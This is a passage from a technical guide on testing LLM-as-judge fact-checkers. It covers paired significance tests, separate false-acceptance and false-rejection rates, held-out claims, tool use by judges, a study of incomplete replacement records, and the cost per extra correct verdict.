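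p = 2 × [C(11, 0) + C(11, 1) + C(11, 2)] / 2¹¹ = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.065

This is just short of the usual 5% standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this exact form. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, uses an approximation that suits larger counts:

χ² = (|9 − 2| − 1)² / (9 + 2) = 3.27

This gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the operator had treated the two results as coming from separate sets of 1,000 claims, the p-value would have been about 0.63, so using the same claims makes the test far more sensitive.

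Comparing two judges on the same claims can also save a lot of labelling. With only two possible labels, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, so an operator can run both on 10,000 unlabelled claims and have people label only the disagreements, about 110 at the rate above. The labellers shouldn't know which judge gave which verdict. The results show which judge is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

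Small test sets can't reliably detect small gains. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways to reduce bias in judges that choose the better of two answers. With 400 pairs of answers, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least four or five percentage points or so. Detecting the gain from a calculator, which is at most 0.9 points, would require a much larger test set or one with extra numerical claims. If the set has extra numerical claims, the operator has to scale the measured gain down to reflect their normal share.

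An operator who tries many remedies will find some that seem to work only by chance. *LLMAdBench* uses the Holm procedure to correct for this. With twelve comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12 to count as significant, the next smallest below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails.

The test also needs a rule for scoring failed runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* excludes abstentions and failed calls, and notes that two judges' overall accuracies may therefore cover different claims. Under that rule, a judge whose code crashes on the hardest claims would look more accurate than it is. It is safer to count a crash as a wrong verdict, or to score whatever fallback the judge will use in practice.

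### Why the two kinds of error need separate figures

A remedy can leave accuracy unchanged and still change every score that the judge produces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship. If a share θ of claims is really supported, and the judge has a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*, it will on average report this share as supported:

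reported share = θ × (1 − r) + (1 − θ) × a

Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. Suppose a stricter prompt reverses the two rates. On a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, both versions are 80% accurate, but they give very different scores to the model whose claims they check:

| Claims really supported | Reported, 30% false acceptances and 10% false rejections | Reported, 10% false acceptances and 30% false rejections |
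|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 84% | 64% |

Changing the prompt between two evaluations could easily make someone think the model had become much worse. Separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims show whether a remedy has only moved the judge's threshold.

If the operator knows both rates, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true share:

θ = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − r)

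For the first judge, a reported 60% corrects to (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. The rates used in the correction have to come from labelled claims, and the estimate is only as accurate as those rates. When that judge reports 30%, Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled cases, even with unlimited verdicts to correct.

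### Testing on fresh claims

An operator who reads the judge's errors before writing a new prompt will fit the prompt to those claims, partly without meaning to. Choosing the best of several prompts has the same effect. Suppose ten new prompts are no better than the old one, and each changes whether the judge is right on 20 of 200 test claims, with each change equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. Each prompt then has a 5.8% chance of raising accuracy by at least four percentage points, which requires at least 14 corrections and at most 6 new errors. If the prompts' changes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%.

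The operator should set some labelled claims aside before reading any errors, and test the judge on them only once, after choosing the prompt, examples and tolerances. All claims about the same document should be set aside or kept together, because a judge that misreads the document may misjudge several of them for the same reason.

Writing down the expected gain before the test also helps. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictions in advance, most with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Remedies that sound convincing may not succeed much more often than these predictions did.

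### Tools on tasks that don't need them

The judge built by Findeis and colleagues first checks whether each tool would be useful. To do this, a language model answers short questions about each of the two answers being compared, such as whether it involves arithmetic that needs careful checking. The judge then runs every tool that seems useful. If none does, it falls back on an ordinary judge without tools. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, it chooses at random between running them and using the ordinary judge.

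On the three datasets that the tools were meant for, the judge fell back on the ordinary method in at most 2.2% of cases. Findeis and colleagues also tested it on general chat and on requests that a model should refuse, where the tools were of little use. It fell back in 73.9% of those cases and still used tools in the rest, about a quarter.

Agreement with the correct choices fell by less than two percentage points, and it rose slightly for the weakest judge. But any loss must come from the quarter of cases in which the judge used tools, so a two-point loss overall would mean a loss of nearly eight points on those cases.

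Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases in which the judge used tools and chose wrongly. In nine of them, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. In 18 of the 30 cases, including six of those nine, the ordinary judge was wrong too.

The largest loss came on simple programming problems, where accuracy fell by up to nine points, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors. Ordinary GPT-4 judges already got more than 97% of these problems right, which left at most five of the 164 in each set to correct. On hard contest problems, the same tool raised one judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%.

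Findeis and colleagues recommend activating a tool only for a narrow range of tasks where it is likely to help. An operator should also run the new judge on a sample of ordinary claims and record both how often it uses the tool and how often it is right.

### Matched controls for a judge with a reference record

A remedy can work well in a test and fail when the information it supplies is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this with judges that check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, according to the publisher's index. For each they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

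- The wrong answer cites the old standard after its replacement.
- One correct answer cites the new standard.
- Another cites the old standard, but the question is about a date before the replacement.
- The last, a decoy, cites a different old standard that a newer one has updated without replacing.

A judge that objects to every old document would catch all the wrong answers but also reject the last two kinds of correct answer. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers but also rejected 43 of the 48 that were correct for their date. With two worked examples in the prompt, it rejected only 5 of those correct answers and still caught about 43 of the wrong ones, as calculated from the published scores. This is one of the clearer cases of examples improving a judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

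In the main experiment, the judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. Some also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers. Their false rejections of decoys fell too, from 8 to 0 for GPT-5.5 and from 9 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a program that looked up the record would have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence about the judges.

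Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 wrong answers each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
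| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the documents were the same. With the "in force" line, no judge caught any answer it had missed without the line. The same happened when the researchers deleted a second random selection, which shared half its items with the first. The judges caught far fewer answers even when they were told, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded.

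Warning the judges about gaps restored most of the catches for three of them, but their false rejections of decoys also returned to roughly the old level. They seem to have stopped relying on the record, rather than weighing it against the documents. In Claude's recovery, eight verdicts changed, all for the better (p = 0.008), but the Holm correction for twelve comparisons raises this p-value to 0.062.

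These figures suggest an arrangement that Shah and colleagues did not test, in which a program looks up the record and the judge checks only the documents. Flagging any answer that fails either check would catch the 24 wrong answers still in the record plus those in the "documents only" column. For Gemma, the total would be 37 of 48, compared with 29 when it was given the record and the warning, but it would also reject 6 decoys instead of 1. For the other three judges, the result would be about the same as with the warning.

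The experiment covers one collection of documents and one kind of error, but it applies directly to glossaries, domain notes and other reference material. An operator can delete some entries, rerun the judge on the claims that depend on them, and check whether the judge does worse than it did with no notes.

The results also depend on the scoring. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. When given only the documents, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but never because it thought the standard was out of date. If any objection had counted, Gemini would have seemed unable to tell which documents were in force.

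### What the remedies cost

Published costs are hard to compare because the tasks and prices differ. The most useful figure is the extra cost per additional correct verdict. The results of Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues for judges of research reports allow a rough calculation:

| Change of judge | Extra cost per claim | Extra correct verdicts per 100 claims | Cost per extra correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
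| From GPT-Researcher to DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | $0.03 | 7.2 | $0.42 |
| From ten claims at a time to one at a time | $0.95 | 7.1 | $13.38 |

The two steps produce almost the same gain, but the second costs about 32 times as much per correction. That extra cost may still be worthwhile for a medical report, but probably not for filtering millions of training examples.

Searching only when the judge is unsure also saves money. In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA cases from memory at a 20% error limit, so it needed searches for only the other 55%. The smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%, so a cheaper judge can cost more in searches. Reading nine search results instead of three did not help. The share of cases that received a verdict barely changed on three datasets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA.

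Changing the prompt is usually cheaper than making extra calls to the model. In Soumik's comparison, a scoring rubric or chain of thought needed only one call per verdict, while judging each pair in both orders took two and a majority vote took three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a rubric, chain of thought and both orders, agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs at about $0.001 per pair. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The 1.5-point gap is too small to show that Gemini was better, but there was no sign that paying 15 times as much helped.

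Supplying the answers by hand is cheaper still. Three runs on each of 40 errors take 120 calls, which would cost between 12 cents and $1.80 at Soumik's prices. Most of the work is writing the 80 sentences.
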